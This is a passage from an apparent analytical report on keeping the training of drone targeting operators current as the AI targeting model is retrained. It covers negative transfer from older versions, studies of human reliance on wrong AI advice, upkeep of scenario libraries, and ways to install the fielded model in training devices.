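The B-52 result could even be a reason not to train on an out-of-date device. Training to a fixed standard is effective because it makes students master the task they practice. If the standard is "make no mistakes with version 1", the students who master it will have the strongest habits to unlearn. An instructor could reduce this risk by testing students on the fielded version, even if they practice partly on an older one.

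### Can operators relearn on the job?

This may not matter much, because operators use the real system every day. Much of what Holm learned in January also helps her check any version. She learned to look for a gun barrel, follow tracks in the mud, and zoom in before reporting.

Most updates presumably also improve the model, or developers would not release them. Version 7 finds tanks that version 1 missed under nets, and Holm benefits as soon as she notices the boxes. Her old habits may also fade. Stewart and colleagues report that people forget procedures and other mental skills much faster than physical skills such as steering an aircraft. By April, Holm may remember little about which tractors confused version 1.

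People adjust when a model changes, though not always quickly. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a study in which people solved 30 chess problems with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 20 problems and only 20 per cent after that. This group chose a good move on about 70 per cent of the last ten problems before the change, 21 per cent of the next five and 33 per cent of the final five. There was no comparable drop in the quality of the moves they chose before seeing the advice, so their own chess had not suddenly got worse.

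Of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough for comparison, only four got back to at least 90 per cent of their previous level by the end. Ten problems may have been too few for a full recovery. The change was also far more drastic than a normal retraining, since no developer would knowingly release a model that is wrong four times out of five. The study shows how people react to a collapse in accuracy, not to an update that improves accuracy but changes which cases the model gets wrong.

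Relearning depends on finding out when the model was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

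When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. They apparently learned nothing about which kind of assistant they had. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Five conversations are a short trial, and an articulate assistant, unlike a box on a screen, can argue for a wrong answer.

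Other recent work suggests that people often accept bad suggestions when they have no easy way to check them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where a model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

General skill at reading images offers only partial protection against bad AI advice. Liu also reanalysed a study of people who averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology. In five cases where the AI gave misleading advice, their accuracy fell from 51 to 44 per cent after they saw it. In a similar study about art, the accuracy of people without special expertise fell from 51 to 34 per cent. The tasks were different, so experience alone may not explain the gap between the groups.

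Operators may also get patchy feedback, depending on what they do. If Holm reports a boxed wreck and a drone strikes it, the video may show that the vehicle was already burnt out. If she ignores a box at the edge of a field, the tank drives away and nobody tells her that the model was right. If she misses a gun beside a hedge and it opens fire that evening, nobody may connect the attack with what she missed on her screen that morning. She could therefore learn from experience to stop trusting boxes on wrecks, after at least one wasted strike, but never learn to trust boxes at field edges or to search the hedges.

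Learning takes even longer when the objects are rare. Suppose Holm needs ten confirmed examples to learn how a new version handles guns beside hedges. If one such gun appears each week and she finds out the truth about one in five, she will need 50 weeks. A model retrained every two weeks would have gone through 25 releases by then.

A training device can provide much better feedback because the instructor knows what is in every scene, can show twenty guns beside hedges in an hour, and can reveal the answer after each one. But what the trainee learns about the model is only as current as the version on the device.

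### Practice with several versions

If no training device can keep up with every release, instructors could teach operators to expect the model to change. For example, an instructor could show a trainee the same scene with the boxes drawn by versions 5, 6 and 7. If the versions give different results for a gun beside a hedge, the trainee has to look at the picture and decide before the instructor reveals the answer. Ideally, the trainee learns to check what is on the ground and to treat each version's behavior as temporary.

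*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the nearest evidence, having analysed results from 280 people. Each person coached a simulated agent as it moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the software offered an updated agent that might be better or worse. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

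One group watched both agents on the grid where its members had just given their coaching, and another watched them on a grid where the two agents' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, the second group chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the first. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so trainees' opinions may be a poor way to choose between the two methods, just as satisfaction surveys were a poor way to check the Air Force's simulators.

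For targeting, this suggests that instructors should pick scenes where the versions disagree. Twenty random clips might contain only one or two disagreements, and a trainee could watch all of them without learning what had changed.

But the participants chose between two agents and weren't asked to check individual labels. The researchers also didn't test the main benefit instructors would hope for, which is that people who have compared several versions cope better with one they have never seen.

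Practice with several versions could also do harm. In the assembly-line game, players hardly improved when mistakes were scattered across all kinds of object. Mistakes may look just as scattered to a trainee who mixes up three versions, because the model draws a box around the gun beside the hedge on Monday and not on Tuesday. The trainee might conclude that the model is unpredictable and stop using it. In Liu's reanalysis of the art study, people who lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, so distrusting the model can also lead to mistakes.

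Teaching people to judge themselves better also doesn't necessarily make them better at checking. Liu examined a study of logical reasoning in which a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance. Their average error in estimating it fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but the tutorial made no clear difference to their accuracy on problems where the AI's advice was wrong. A course on checking should therefore count how many wrong labels its trainees catch and how many right ones they reject.

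Given this evidence, it seems sensible for trainees to practice mostly on the fielded version and briefly compare it with the version they used before. They can then learn the current pattern and see that it changes. This would fit easily into differences training, which covers only what has changed between two versions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained people on one version of a targeting aid and then tested them on a later one, though armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The update experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes closest, but its players labelled coloured shapes, got feedback after every choice, and switched to the new version immediately after practising on the old one. Holm had a gap of about three months and gets much less feedback.

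Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by dividing trainees at random into three groups. The first would practise finding vehicles in drone video without a model, the second with an old version, and the third with the fielded version. All three would then use the fielded version on the same new scenes, without being told which answers were right.

If the second group did worse than the first, practice on the old version would have caused negative transfer. If it scored between the other two, the outdated simulator would still be useful, and the gap between the second and third groups would measure the benefit of updating it. If the second and third groups did equally well, the school could safely skip that update. Researchers would need to count missed vehicles and false reports separately, since an old habit can reduce one while increasing the other.

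A desktop program could run this test without a full simulator by playing recorded video with the stored boxes from each version. The result would apply only to the pair of versions tested, so researchers would have to repeat the test with pairs that differ a little and pairs that differ a lot. They could then find out how compatible a new version must be with the old one for operators to switch safely without fresh practice.

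## How scenario libraries and course material go out of date

A school can install a new targeting model on release day and still teach lessons about the old one. Instructors write many exercises around a particular mistake the model makes, and the next retraining may remove that mistake.

Suppose Sergeant Holm's school has an exercise about an inflatable rocket launcher. An instructor wrote it because version 1 of the targeting model drew a box around the decoy and scored it 0.74. The trainee should notice that the launcher has left no tracks and gives off no engine heat, and reject the box. The answer key gives one point for the rejection.

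Developers trained version 7 on hundreds of pictures of such decoys, and it gives this one a score of 0.22. That is below the display threshold of 0.60, so no box appears. The trainee has nothing to reject and may never look at the decoy. Depending on how the instructor worded the answer key, either every trainee now gets the point or none can. If they all get it, the school may mistake the higher pass rate for better teaching.

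Wrecks caused no trouble when the instructor wrote the library, so no exercise covers the false boxes that version 7 draws around burnt-out vehicles. Trainees can therefore get full marks on the newest model without seeing this typical mistake.

### What ages, and how fast

The table gives rough estimates of the rates for a model that developers retrain often. These rates would differ greatly between wartime and peacetime.

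| Material | What makes it out of date | Likely rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy equipment and decoys in the scenes | New equipment or a new disguise | Weeks to months in a war, years in peacetime |
| Terrain and season | The unit moves, or the leaves fall | A few times a year |
| Scripted boxes and labels | Retraining or a new display threshold | Every release |
| Instructors' notes on the model's mistakes | Retraining | Every release |
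| Instructors' notes on recognising vehicles | New equipment or a new disguise | Months to years |
| Answer key: what is really in the scene | Only an edit to the scene | Rarely |
| Answer key: which boxes to accept or reject | Retraining or a new display threshold | Every release |
| Manuals | New menus, labels or procedures | Months to years |

Matlack and Gill (2026) write in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a study of drone training in wartime Ukraine, that unmanned systems produced today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures in six months.

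The answer key has one row for what is in the scene and another for what the model marks, because only the second changes when the model is retrained. A decoy in a recorded scene will always be a decoy, but whether the model draws a box around it for the trainee to reject depends on the model. If instructors store the two rows separately, they can keep the first and regenerate the second after each model release.

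### Scripted boxes and live ones

In a scripted scenario, the boxes are part of the recording. The author draws them by hand or saves them from one run of a model. The training device plays them back unchanged, so every new release of the model can make some of them wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, retraining changed 102 results, so each image had an 89.8 per cent chance of keeping its result. If a scripted scenario contains ten objects and the changes fall at random, the chance that all ten results are still correct for the new version is:

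**0.898¹⁰ ≈ 0.34**

About two thirds of such scenarios would need correcting after a single release.

If the device runs the fielded model on the scene, the boxes always come from the current version. The scene then goes out of date only when the threat changes, for instance when the enemy starts putting heaters inside its decoys. But an exercise can still stop teaching its lesson, as happened with the inflatable launcher, so somebody still has to look for such exercises.

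A scripted mistake happens every time, so an instructor who wants to show a rare error may reasonably script it, provided the trainees know that the current version of the model might not make it.

### Replaying the library after each release

Finding the exercises that no longer work is mostly a job for software. It requires a teaching point that a computer can check, such as "the model draws a launcher box on object 3, and object 3 is a decoy". A school could then do the following for each new version:

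1. Technicians run the new version on every scene, at the threshold that units use, and save all the boxes, labels and scores.
2. Software compares the results with those from the previous version, object by object.
3. Software flags each scenario whose teaching point has vanished. An instructor repairs it, perhaps by putting in a newer decoy, or moves it to an archive.
4. Instructors look through the rest of the library for new mistakes, including negative flips. Some of these scenes will already make good exercises.
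5. Instructors build new scenarios from mistakes that operators have logged in the field, and try each one on the new version before adding it.

The trial in the last step is necessary because developers may retrain the model on the same logged clips, as they did on Project Maven. The logged mistakes are therefore the ones the next version is least likely to repeat.

A second problem with sharing clips is that a model trained on the school's own scenes may do well on them and still fail on similar scenes in the field. The school could avoid this by withholding some clips from the developers, but the model would then lose useful training data.

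The log will also contain more false boxes than misses, because nobody logs a gun that both the model and the operator overlooked. Instructors would have to look for those misses in other records, such as reports of where enemy fire came from.

Technicians should replay the archive along with the active library, because retraining can bring back an old mistake and make the exercise about it useful again.

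### An example with 200 scenarios

A hypothetical library has 200 scenarios, of which 120 depend on a particular mistake by the model and 80 rehearse procedures such as reporting a target. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Subject of the scenario | Total | Still works with the new version | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false box | 70 | 52 | 18 |
| A missed target | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| A procedure | 80 | 76 | 4 |
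| All | 200 | 166 | 34 |

In the four flagged procedure scenarios, the new version misses the tank that the trainee is meant to report. Instructors can turn these scenarios into lessons about missed targets.

A quarter of the 120 scenarios about mistakes (30) no longer serve their purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two equally accurate image classifiers. If the classifiers' differences split evenly, switching from one to the other would correct a similar share of the mistakes, 24 per cent. A release that improved the model's accuracy would probably correct more.

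Replaying the scenarios takes little staff time. If each lasts five minutes, the library contains just under 17 hours of video, which a computer can process unattended. An instructor who spends ten minutes on each flagged scenario needs less than six hours. Writing replacements takes much longer. At three hours each, 30 new scenarios would take 90 hours, more than the 80 or so that one person working full time has in a fortnight.

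If each fortnightly release put a quarter of the remaining scenarios out of date and nobody maintained the library, about 21 of the 120 scenarios would still be current after six releases, or 12 weeks. The real decline would probably be slower, because every version misidentifies some of the same objects and some old mistakes return.

If one instructor instead writes ten new scenarios per release, the stock falls to 40 and stays there, because a quarter of the 40, or ten, go out of date with each release. Forty may well be enough for a short course. A school with one instructor to spare would do better with a small, current library than a large one that nobody checks.

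### Does anyone do this?

*Simulator Common Architecture and Requirements (SCARS)* (Delgadillo and Baker, 2026) describes a U.S. Air Force programme that would make such a loop easier to run. The Air Force has training devices for more than 50 types of aircraft and other systems, and it can reuse very little from one device in another. The programme is introducing shared software, including tools for mission scenarios and simulated threats in fiscal 2026 and a common simulation of targeting pods in fiscal 2028. Engineers might then write the replay software once instead of separately for each device.

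The briefing also lists replay tools, but these are for debriefing crews after an exercise. It does not mention running stored scenarios against new versions of a targeting model, and Matlack and Gill do not describe Ukrainian schools doing so. An armed force could do this without publicising it.

Suppliers sell related tools for testing. According to Halldale's *Taking Field Trials Into the Simulation Lab*, Tiltan was launching two products in December 2026 for testing sensors and AI in simulation before field trials. To use them in a course, a school would need to add teaching points and have someone review those points.

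### The F-35A course of 2012

Course material can go out of date even when nobody has retrained a model. In autumn 2012, four experienced fighter pilots took a basic F-35A course at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida while testers evaluated it. Gilmore (2013) reported in *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation (OUE)* that the course's electronic lectures and lessons often disagreed with the flight manuals.

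The courseware and simulators lagged up to a year behind changes to the aircraft's software and technical data. Gilmore, who ran the Pentagon's test office, attributed this to the large number of changes and a complex process for controlling them. The contractor had dealt with 51 problem reports on the courseware before the evaluation, and each correction took 24 to 187 days to reach the classroom. The programme was still working on more than 1,400 reports of training problems.

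The electronic testing system sometimes gave students the wrong test or marked their answers incorrectly, so the staff went back to paper. Gilmore does not attribute these errors to outdated answer keys, but they show that computer-generated scores also need checking.

The errors seem to have done little harm on this course. Instructors often spotted and corrected them in class, and the pilots rated their effect on the training between "very low" and "moderate". All four pilots finished in 46 training days, well within the limit of 65. But the group was tiny and had a lot of flying experience, and the course included no combat or night flying. Gilmore warned against using the results to decide whether the system was ready for inexperienced pilots.

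Gilmore asked the programme to correct courseware faster. At the speeds recorded in 2012, a corrected lesson about a targeting model with fortnightly releases would already be out of date when it arrived, because between one and 13 further releases would have come out. Instructors at Eglin could compare a lesson with the flight manual, but no manual lists the mistakes of a newly retrained model. An instructor who hasn't replayed the scenes therefore has little to check the lesson against.

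### How Ukrainian drone schools revise their courses

Ukrainian drone schools change their lessons far more often. The journalist Baker (2025) interviewed staff at three of them for *Ukraine's Drone Schools Change Lessons Biweekly To Keep Up With War*. Dronarium, which has trained more than 16,000 students in Kyiv and Lviv, sometimes changes its lessons every two weeks. Kruk updates some topics every three months.

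Operator courses in Ukraine last from two weeks to five or six, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту*. At Dronarium's fastest pace, lessons could change twice during one of the longer courses.

Much of the new material comes from people at the front. After Kruk's students graduate, they stay in group chats with their instructors, where they ask questions and report new enemy tactics. Instructors from Dronarium visit the front, and serving soldiers visit the school. The head of a third school, Karlsson, Karas & Associates, told Baker that instructors also learn from such visits what they can discard. This is similar to flagging exercises that are no longer useful, but it depends on an instructor noticing them.

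Matlack and Gill interviewed trainers and manufacturers in Ukraine in the third quarter of 2025. They report that instructors at one army centre must practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month. In the 1st Azov Corps, commanders update the unit's own three- to four-week courses every cycle. The interviews are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check these details.

Manufacturers also take part. The best run a 24-hour helpline, sort the problems operators report, and pass each one to their design, production or training staff. CSIS reports that ZIR, which makes the target recognition module described earlier, collects feedback from new pilots and works with drone schools to include its system in their courses. This is the closest of these examples to training on a targeting model, but CSIS doesn't say whether the lessons change when ZIR retrains the model.

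Many Ukrainian pilots have practised on a civilian drone-racing game. The Ukrainian Fight Drone Simulator (UFDS) instead has military scenarios, which its founders took from the front line, according to DroneXL (2026). A team of about 30 people makes it and gives it to the armed forces for free. Euronews (2025) reports that brigades tell the developers about new tactics and other changes at the front.

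Halldale's *UK Partners on Ukrainian Drone Pilot Training* reports that by July 2026 the developers had added exercises in which several drones find a target, hand it over and strike it. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* that they added two Ukrainian interceptor drones, the P1-SUN and the Bullet, in August. These additions were quick by the standards of aircraft simulators, but they concern how drones fly and how crews work together. The reports don't mention a targeting model whose mistakes a trainee could learn.

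Courses abroad have found it harder to keep up. Matlack and Gill report that Ukraine's General Staff announced in March 2026 that it would stop sending recruits to train in partner countries, largely because the partners lacked experience of modern warfare. Australian instructors on INTERFLEX, the British-led training mission, had already rebuilt their curriculum around drones and drawn many of its practical lessons from their Ukrainian trainees, according to Euromaidan Press's *Golden hour doesn’t always exist*.

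None of these accounts measures whether frequent revision makes operators better. They mostly concern drones and enemy tactics, which people at the front can see changing. A graduate who sees a new Russian decoy can describe it in a group chat that evening, but may not realise that last week's release stopped the targeting model from finding guns beside hedges.

Official approval can limit how fast a lesson changes. At the army centre that Matlack and Gill describe, the General Staff sets 70 per cent of the curriculum and instructors choose the other 30 per cent. In a course on a targeting model, the ways to tell a decoy from a real launcher could go in the General Staff's part, since they hold for every version of the model. The current version's mistakes belong in the instructors' part, which they can rewrite the same day.

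## Putting the fielded model into the training device

An instructor can rewrite a lesson about version 7 in an afternoon, but trainees also need a device that reproduces version 7's mistakes. Builders have four main ways to provide one, and the choice largely determines how much work each retraining causes. They can imitate the model with a table of rules, emulate it with another program, run the real software on the training device's computers, or let operators practise on the operational equipment.

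### A table of detection rates

The simplest way to imitate the fielded model is with a table of its detection rates, which requires no image recognition. Engineers measure how often the model finds, say, a towed gun beside a hedge at one kilometre, and enter that rate in the training device. If the rate is 60 per cent, the device draws a box around six in ten such guns. Unlike boxes saved with a recorded scene, the table works in any scene an instructor builds.

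Builders have long treated sensors similarly. According to Caylor, they almost always simulate equipment that emits or receives signals rather than install it. A table of rates runs on a cheap laptop, and using one means the supplier never has to hand over the model's weights.

After each retraining, engineers have to measure every rate again. Suppose the table covers 120 combinations of eight kinds of vehicle, five kinds of cover and three distances. Estimating one rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 labelled pictures, so the whole table needs about 12,000. Once the pictures exist, software can run a new version of the model on them overnight. But people have to keep adding pictures as vehicles and camouflage change, and keep them out of the model's training data.

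The table also loses any pattern within a combination. Version 7 might miss guns beside hedges mainly when the barrel points away from the camera, but the device would hide the same share of guns at random. Sergeant Holm would learn that the model is unreliable along hedges, but not which guns it is likely to miss.

### Emulation and the Navy's FENIX trainer

An emulation is a separate program that behaves like the original without containing its code. The Navy's small F-35 trainer, FENIX, appears to be one, judging by its full name, the F-35 Emulated Non-Operational Flight Program Interoperability Experience. The Navy has published little about how it works. It is meant to let pilots practise repeatedly at low cost. Capt. James Rorer of the F-35 programme office told Luckenbaugh and others at a conference that pilots could use it to do things "over and over and over again", find their mistakes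 and correct them.

When an aircraft's software changes, the engineers who maintain its emulation must learn what changed and rewrite the matching part. They cannot do this for a retrained targeting model because it comes with no list of its new mistakes.

Engineers could instead emulate the fielded model with a smaller one. They would run the fielded model on a large set of images and train the smaller model to produce the same boxes. They would have to repeat this after each retraining, but nobody would have to label the images, because the fielded model's boxes serve as the labels. The smaller model could pick up patterns that a table misses, such as the effect of the direction of a gun's barrel.

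The copy would also make some mistakes of its own. It is worth having only if it matches the new version more closely than the previous version of the real model does. In the earlier example, the old and new versions gave different results on 102 of 1,000 images. If the copy differs from the new version on 60 images, it brings trainees closer to what they will use in operations, but if it differs on 150, they would do better to practise on the previous version.

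### The real software on the trainer's computers

The F-35 In-a-Box is the simulated aircraft inside the Joint Simulation Environment. It contains the jet's operational flight program, models of its radar and cameras, and the "fusion" software that combines their data, according to *Joint Simulation Environment*, a set of Navy slides (Smith, 2018). Smith notes that the F-35 In-a-Box was the only part of the facility whose design and configuration the government did not directly control. Government engineers would therefore have needed the supplier's cooperation to replace a component.

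Engineers are virtualising other flight programs, which means running them on ordinary servers inside software that imitates the aircraft's own computer. AFLCMC's *Advanced Training and Simulation Review* names projects for the F-16, B-1 and B-52. The B-1's larger simulators already use the bomber's actual avionics software, and by 2025 engineers had put one new release into several kinds of flight and maintenance trainer, reusing designs across the devices to avoid repeating work. The B-1's smaller cockpit procedures trainers had fallen behind, and engineers were still updating them to match the aircraft under a contract awarded in July 2022.

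With this design, engineers deliver the new model file after a retraining, install it and check that it works. Nobody has to describe or copy the model's behaviour.

Flight software normally runs in continuous time, but an instructor wants to freeze the exercise to explain something, move the aircraft back to the start of an attack, or skip an uneventful hour of cruising. Some avionics handle this badly. Caylor, in *Concurrent Development*, describes a simulator for the C-130J transport whose navigation system, in one of its backup modes, interpreted a freeze as an enormous headwind holding the aircraft still. After a one-minute freeze, the false wind took three minutes to disappear.

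The usual guide to such problems is ARINC Report 610, which an airline engineering committee first adopted in 1986. It lists the functions that a simulator needs from aircraft equipment, such as freezing, repositioning, saving a moment to return to, and running faster than real time. The first edition listed 17 functions. The second listed 32 and ran to 188 pages. Companies ignored many of its recommendations, mainly because they expected full compliance to cost too much. In 2001, the committee cut the third edition to 22 functions and 28 pages.

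A programme can sometimes follow the guide without changing the flight program. The maker of the C-130J's navigation system found that 10 of the 32 functions disturbed the system unacceptably. The engineers then looked for ways around each problem, such as a note in the instructor's handbook about when not to speed up time. Caylor reports that the programme eventually decided the flight programs needed no changes.

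A targeting model raises a smaller version of the same problem. A detector that handles each video frame separately is easy to freeze or rewind, but the tracker is harder because it links boxes from one frame to the next. If an instructor moves the drone five kilometres, the tracker may keep drawing boxes for vehicles that are no longer in view, so the training device needs a way to reset it. Engineers should only have to solve this once, unless a later release changes the tracker as well as the weights.

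Maintaining a special version for simulators could avoid changes to the operational software. Caylor describes companies that did this with flight programs. Training had a low priority, nobody maintained the special version, and it came to differ greatly from the one in the aircraft. A training device that uses the same released file as the drone avoids that risk.

### Practising on the operational equipment

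Holm could also practise at her own workstation. During a quiet hour, an instructor would feed recorded drone video into the system she uses every day, and version 7 would draw its boxes on it. After the next retraining, instructors would not have to install the new version separately for training, because she would be practising on the fielded one. They would still have to update the part of the answer key that covers the boxes.

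Embedded training builds training functions into operational equipment. The U.S. Space Force wants something similar for its ground stations. Col. Corey Klopstein, who manages its test and training systems, spoke in November 2025 of letting operators "switch seamlessly" between the operational system and a training environment, according to AFCEA's *Air and Space Force Modeling and Simulation Officials to Industry*. The F-35 already has embedded training, but Rorer said in December 2025 that it could not communicate with the other aircraft on a carrier, such as the F/A-18.

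The services are also connecting aircraft in flight with simulators on the ground. Singsit's *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force first linked a T-7A training jet with its ground simulators. Two months later, Halldale's *F-35 Simulators Link With Six Airborne F/A-18s* (2026) described an exercise that connected four F-35 simulators in California with six F/A-18s in the air. The airborne pilots can face virtual enemies while flying real manoeuvres.

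Such a link may not give crews practice with a targeting model. If the exercise software sends a finished symbol marked "enemy launcher" to the pilot's display, the model has no image to process. To exercise the model, someone has to feed pictures into the system where the camera's pictures normally enter. The linked devices can also have different versions of the model. A crew in a simulator with version 5 might see no box on a vehicle that version 7 has labelled for the crew in the air.

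Practice on operational equipment takes that equipment away from other work, and a simulated target could reach someone who believes it is real. For avionics with built-in training functions, ARINC Report 610 recommends a physical pin that indicates whether the equipment is in an aircraft or a simulator, and a continuous signal from the simulator's computer. If either is missing, the training functions switch off. A workstation like Holm's cannot use the pin because it is used for both operations and training. It would need other protection, such as a permanent banner and a block on sending training reports to the live network.

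| Design | Work after each retraining | What may still differ from operations |
|---|---|---|
| Table of detection rates | Measure every rate again | Which individual objects the model misses |
| Emulation by a second model | Train the copy again and test it | The copy's own mistakes |
| Real model on trainer computers | Deliver, install and check the new file | Borderline scores, speed and the images |
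| Operational equipment | Nothing on the device | The images |

For a model that changes every few weeks, the last two designs look much more practical. Operational equipment suits units whose operators work at desks, and a school with no such equipment to spare can run the real model on its own computers. A table of rates is still useful for beginners, who first need to learn that a field may not be empty just because the model has drawn no box there.

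### Following one file from the registry

Suppose developers add version 8 to their model registry on a Monday, and Holm's old school wants it on its trainers.

Besides the weights, the school needs the list of labels, the display threshold, and the code that resizes each frame before the model processes it. A trainer that crops the picture differently can produce different boxes from the same weights. A container can hold all of this, bundling a program with the other software it depends on. Fields and colleagues, engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, recommend sending an identical bundle to the aircraft and the trainer at the same time. They call this "hyper-concurrency".

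The paper is mainly a proposal. Its worked example ends with a simulator that approximates a training device, and does not cover keeping one up to date. According to the paper, the approach will probably also be much harder to apply to existing aircraft than to new designs.

Next, the bundle must be compatible with the trainer. The image generator must supply frames in the size, colour format and rate that the model requires, and the trainer's display must accept the model's output. If version 8 adds the label "destroyed vehicle" and the display has no symbol for it, the software may show the wrong symbol or none. Automatic tests can catch this mismatch, but an engineer has to fix it.

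The trainer's processor may differ from the drone's. To save power, developers often convert a drone's model to 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, while a desktop computer typically uses more precise numbers. A vehicle that scores 0.602 on the drone might therefore score 0.598 on the trainer, and if the threshold is 0.60, the trainer won't draw a box around it. A drone's chip that processes five frames a second also updates its boxes less often than a desktop card that processes thirty. To match the drone, the school can load the 8-bit version and slow the trainer down.

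It could also buy the same chip the drone uses, which would remove most of these differences. But Caylor warns that aircraft get priority over simulators for parts, and that maintenance crews sometimes take parts from simulators.

An official has to decide the model file's classification level before it leaves the developers' network. Weights trained on classified pictures may be classified too, and anyone who has them can search for disguises that fool the model. If the school's trainers are cleared only for unclassified material, the school may have to use a table or an emulation instead. The official could save time by setting a rule in advance for all versions trained on the same sources, with a new decision required when a new source of pictures is added.

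The trainer also needs an authority to operate, which is a senior official's formal acceptance of the system's security risk. A software change can trigger a new security review. Fields and colleagues argue that simultaneous delivery requires a continuous authority to operate, under which officials approve the update process and its safeguards, and updates that pass through it need no new certification. They also propose separating mission software from anything that affects flight safety. A trainer's targeting model seems a good candidate for this process, provided its file contains only numbers, because some common model formats can run hidden code when opened.

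### Checking that the outputs match

In the most important technical check, technicians play the same recorded frames through the trainer and the fielded system and compare every box, label and score. They don't need to know what the frames actually show, because a good trainer reproduces the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

If none of 1,000 objects gets a different result, the true rate of differences on similar footage is probably below about 0.3 per cent. This follows from the rule of thumb that, with no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 objects with no differences. The frames should include many objects with scores near the threshold, where differences between processors are most likely to change what the operator sees.

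A mismatch can come from an error in the drone rather than the trainer. Fields and colleagues note that engineers have found defects in aircraft systems while integrating the training device, even after the update had reached the field. If the drone's installation has the wrong threshold, this comparison might be the first test to reveal it.

A model that passes the check on recorded footage may still behave differently in a simulated world, and this is the main objection to putting the real model in a trainer. Computer-generated images differ from camera images in texture, noise, blur and lighting, and a model may respond to those differences even if a person barely notices them. Version 8 might find 80 per cent of netted tanks in real video but 95 per cent in the simulator, where every net has the same clean pattern. Trainees would then learn to trust it too much, even though the simulator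 runs the same file as the drone. Engineers can measure the gap by building simulated copies of recorded scenes and comparing the results, but they would have to repeat this for each version, because retraining can change how the model responds to simulated images. Replaying recorded sensor data avoids much of the problem, as long as the recording comes from the same kind of camera and keeps its original quality. But the operator can't change the drone's path in a recording, so if Holm wants to see the gun from the other side of the hedge, there is no footage to show her. A school could reasonably use recordings to teach people when to trust the boxes, and simulated scenes to teach them how to fly the drone and search an area.

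### Installation and rollback

Once version 8 passes, it has to reach every site. If technicians visit 40 sites at two a week, the job takes 20 weeks, and a model updated every two weeks gets ten more releases in that time. A network can deliver the file to all 40 overnight, while the trainers are idle.

Defense One (2024) reported that the Joint Simulation Environment's new sites were to run the same software independently because the facility produced too much data for the Navy to share between sites in real time. This limit matters less for distributing retrained models, because a model file is far smaller than the data from a battle with thousands of simulated objects and can arrive hours late without spoiling an exercise.

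The school should keep version 7 ready in case version 8 fails. If version 8 crashes on the trainers but works on the drones, technicians restore version 7 and tell trainees they are practising on an older model. If units withdraw version 8 because it misses too many guns, the school should remove it from the trainers too and tell anyone who has trained on it.

The trainers should therefore follow a record of what units use, instead of automatically installing the newest file in the registry. When units in different regions have different versions, as Project Maven's deputy chief expected, the school needs the version used by the unit each trainee is about to join.

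| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Build, number and sign the bundle | Nothing in routine cases |
| Interfaces | Test the image format and labels | How to repair a mismatch |
| Classification | Apply an existing rule and log the transfer | The rule, and any exception |
| Security authorisation | Scan the file and prepare the paperwork | Whether to accept the risk |
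| Output check | Run the frames and count differences | The tolerance, and what to do after a failure |
| Installation | Deliver to every site overnight | When a site can stop training |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version | Whether to withdraw a version |

Human approvals take up most of the time. Suppose a new version comes out every two weeks and the automatic steps take one working day in total. Three officials must also approve the classification, the security risk and the results of the output check, one after another, and each needs five working days. Version 8 then reaches the trainers after 16 working days, when version 9 is already out. If the officials instead approve rules in advance and review only exceptions, a routine release takes one working day, which reduces the lag by 1.5 versions.

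Advance approval has a risk, because a rule written for ordinary releases may let an unusual one through. The consequences are milder on a trainer than on a drone, since a bad version on a trainer can give trainees bad habits but can't direct a weapon.

### The Air Force's common architecture

The U.S. Air Force is building infrastructure that could carry such a file. Its SCARS programme is meant to give the service's more than 2,400 training devices common software, computers and security controls. In the design Delgadillo and Baker presented in April 2026, each site gets a "local cloud", a set of servers that hosts simulation software. A network connects the sites to a central operations centre, whose staff can scan devices for weaknesses and install security patches remotely. Shared pipelines let programmers build, test and release simulator software.

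The equipment can apparently handle real flight software as well. In December 2025, AFLCMC reported that the equipment had successfully hosted a virtualised, classified flight program in a demonstration.

Delgadillo and Baker do not mention learned targeting models, but several planned parts of SCARS would help with them. A common simulation of targeting pods, the camera and laser units that aircraft carry under the wing or body, is due in fiscal 2028. If trainers for several aircraft used it, engineers could measure once how a model responds to the simulated images instead of repeating the work for each trainer. Under SCARS, simulators that use aircraft parts must also support functions from the current edition of ARINC Report 610. Software to prepare security paperwork automatically is planned for fiscal 2028 or later.

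The programme publishes its standards once a year, while the model has a new version every fortnight. The annual schedule can still work because the standards mostly govern the connections between components, which ought to change slowly. If the format for images and boxes stays the same all year, the trainer can use all 26 versions of the model without anyone rewriting it.

The annual cycle would become a serious problem if the Air Force bundled the model with other simulator software. The Joint Simulation Environment, for example, plans to deliver a new baseline every six months. If a model updated every two weeks arrived only with those baselines, the simulator's copy would be an average of 6.5 versions behind from that delay alone, or 13 with yearly deliveries. SCARS has a certification process for new software, and the Air Force would have to decide whether each set of weights counts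 as a new application or as data for one it has already certified. Treating the weights as data would suit frequent retraining much better.

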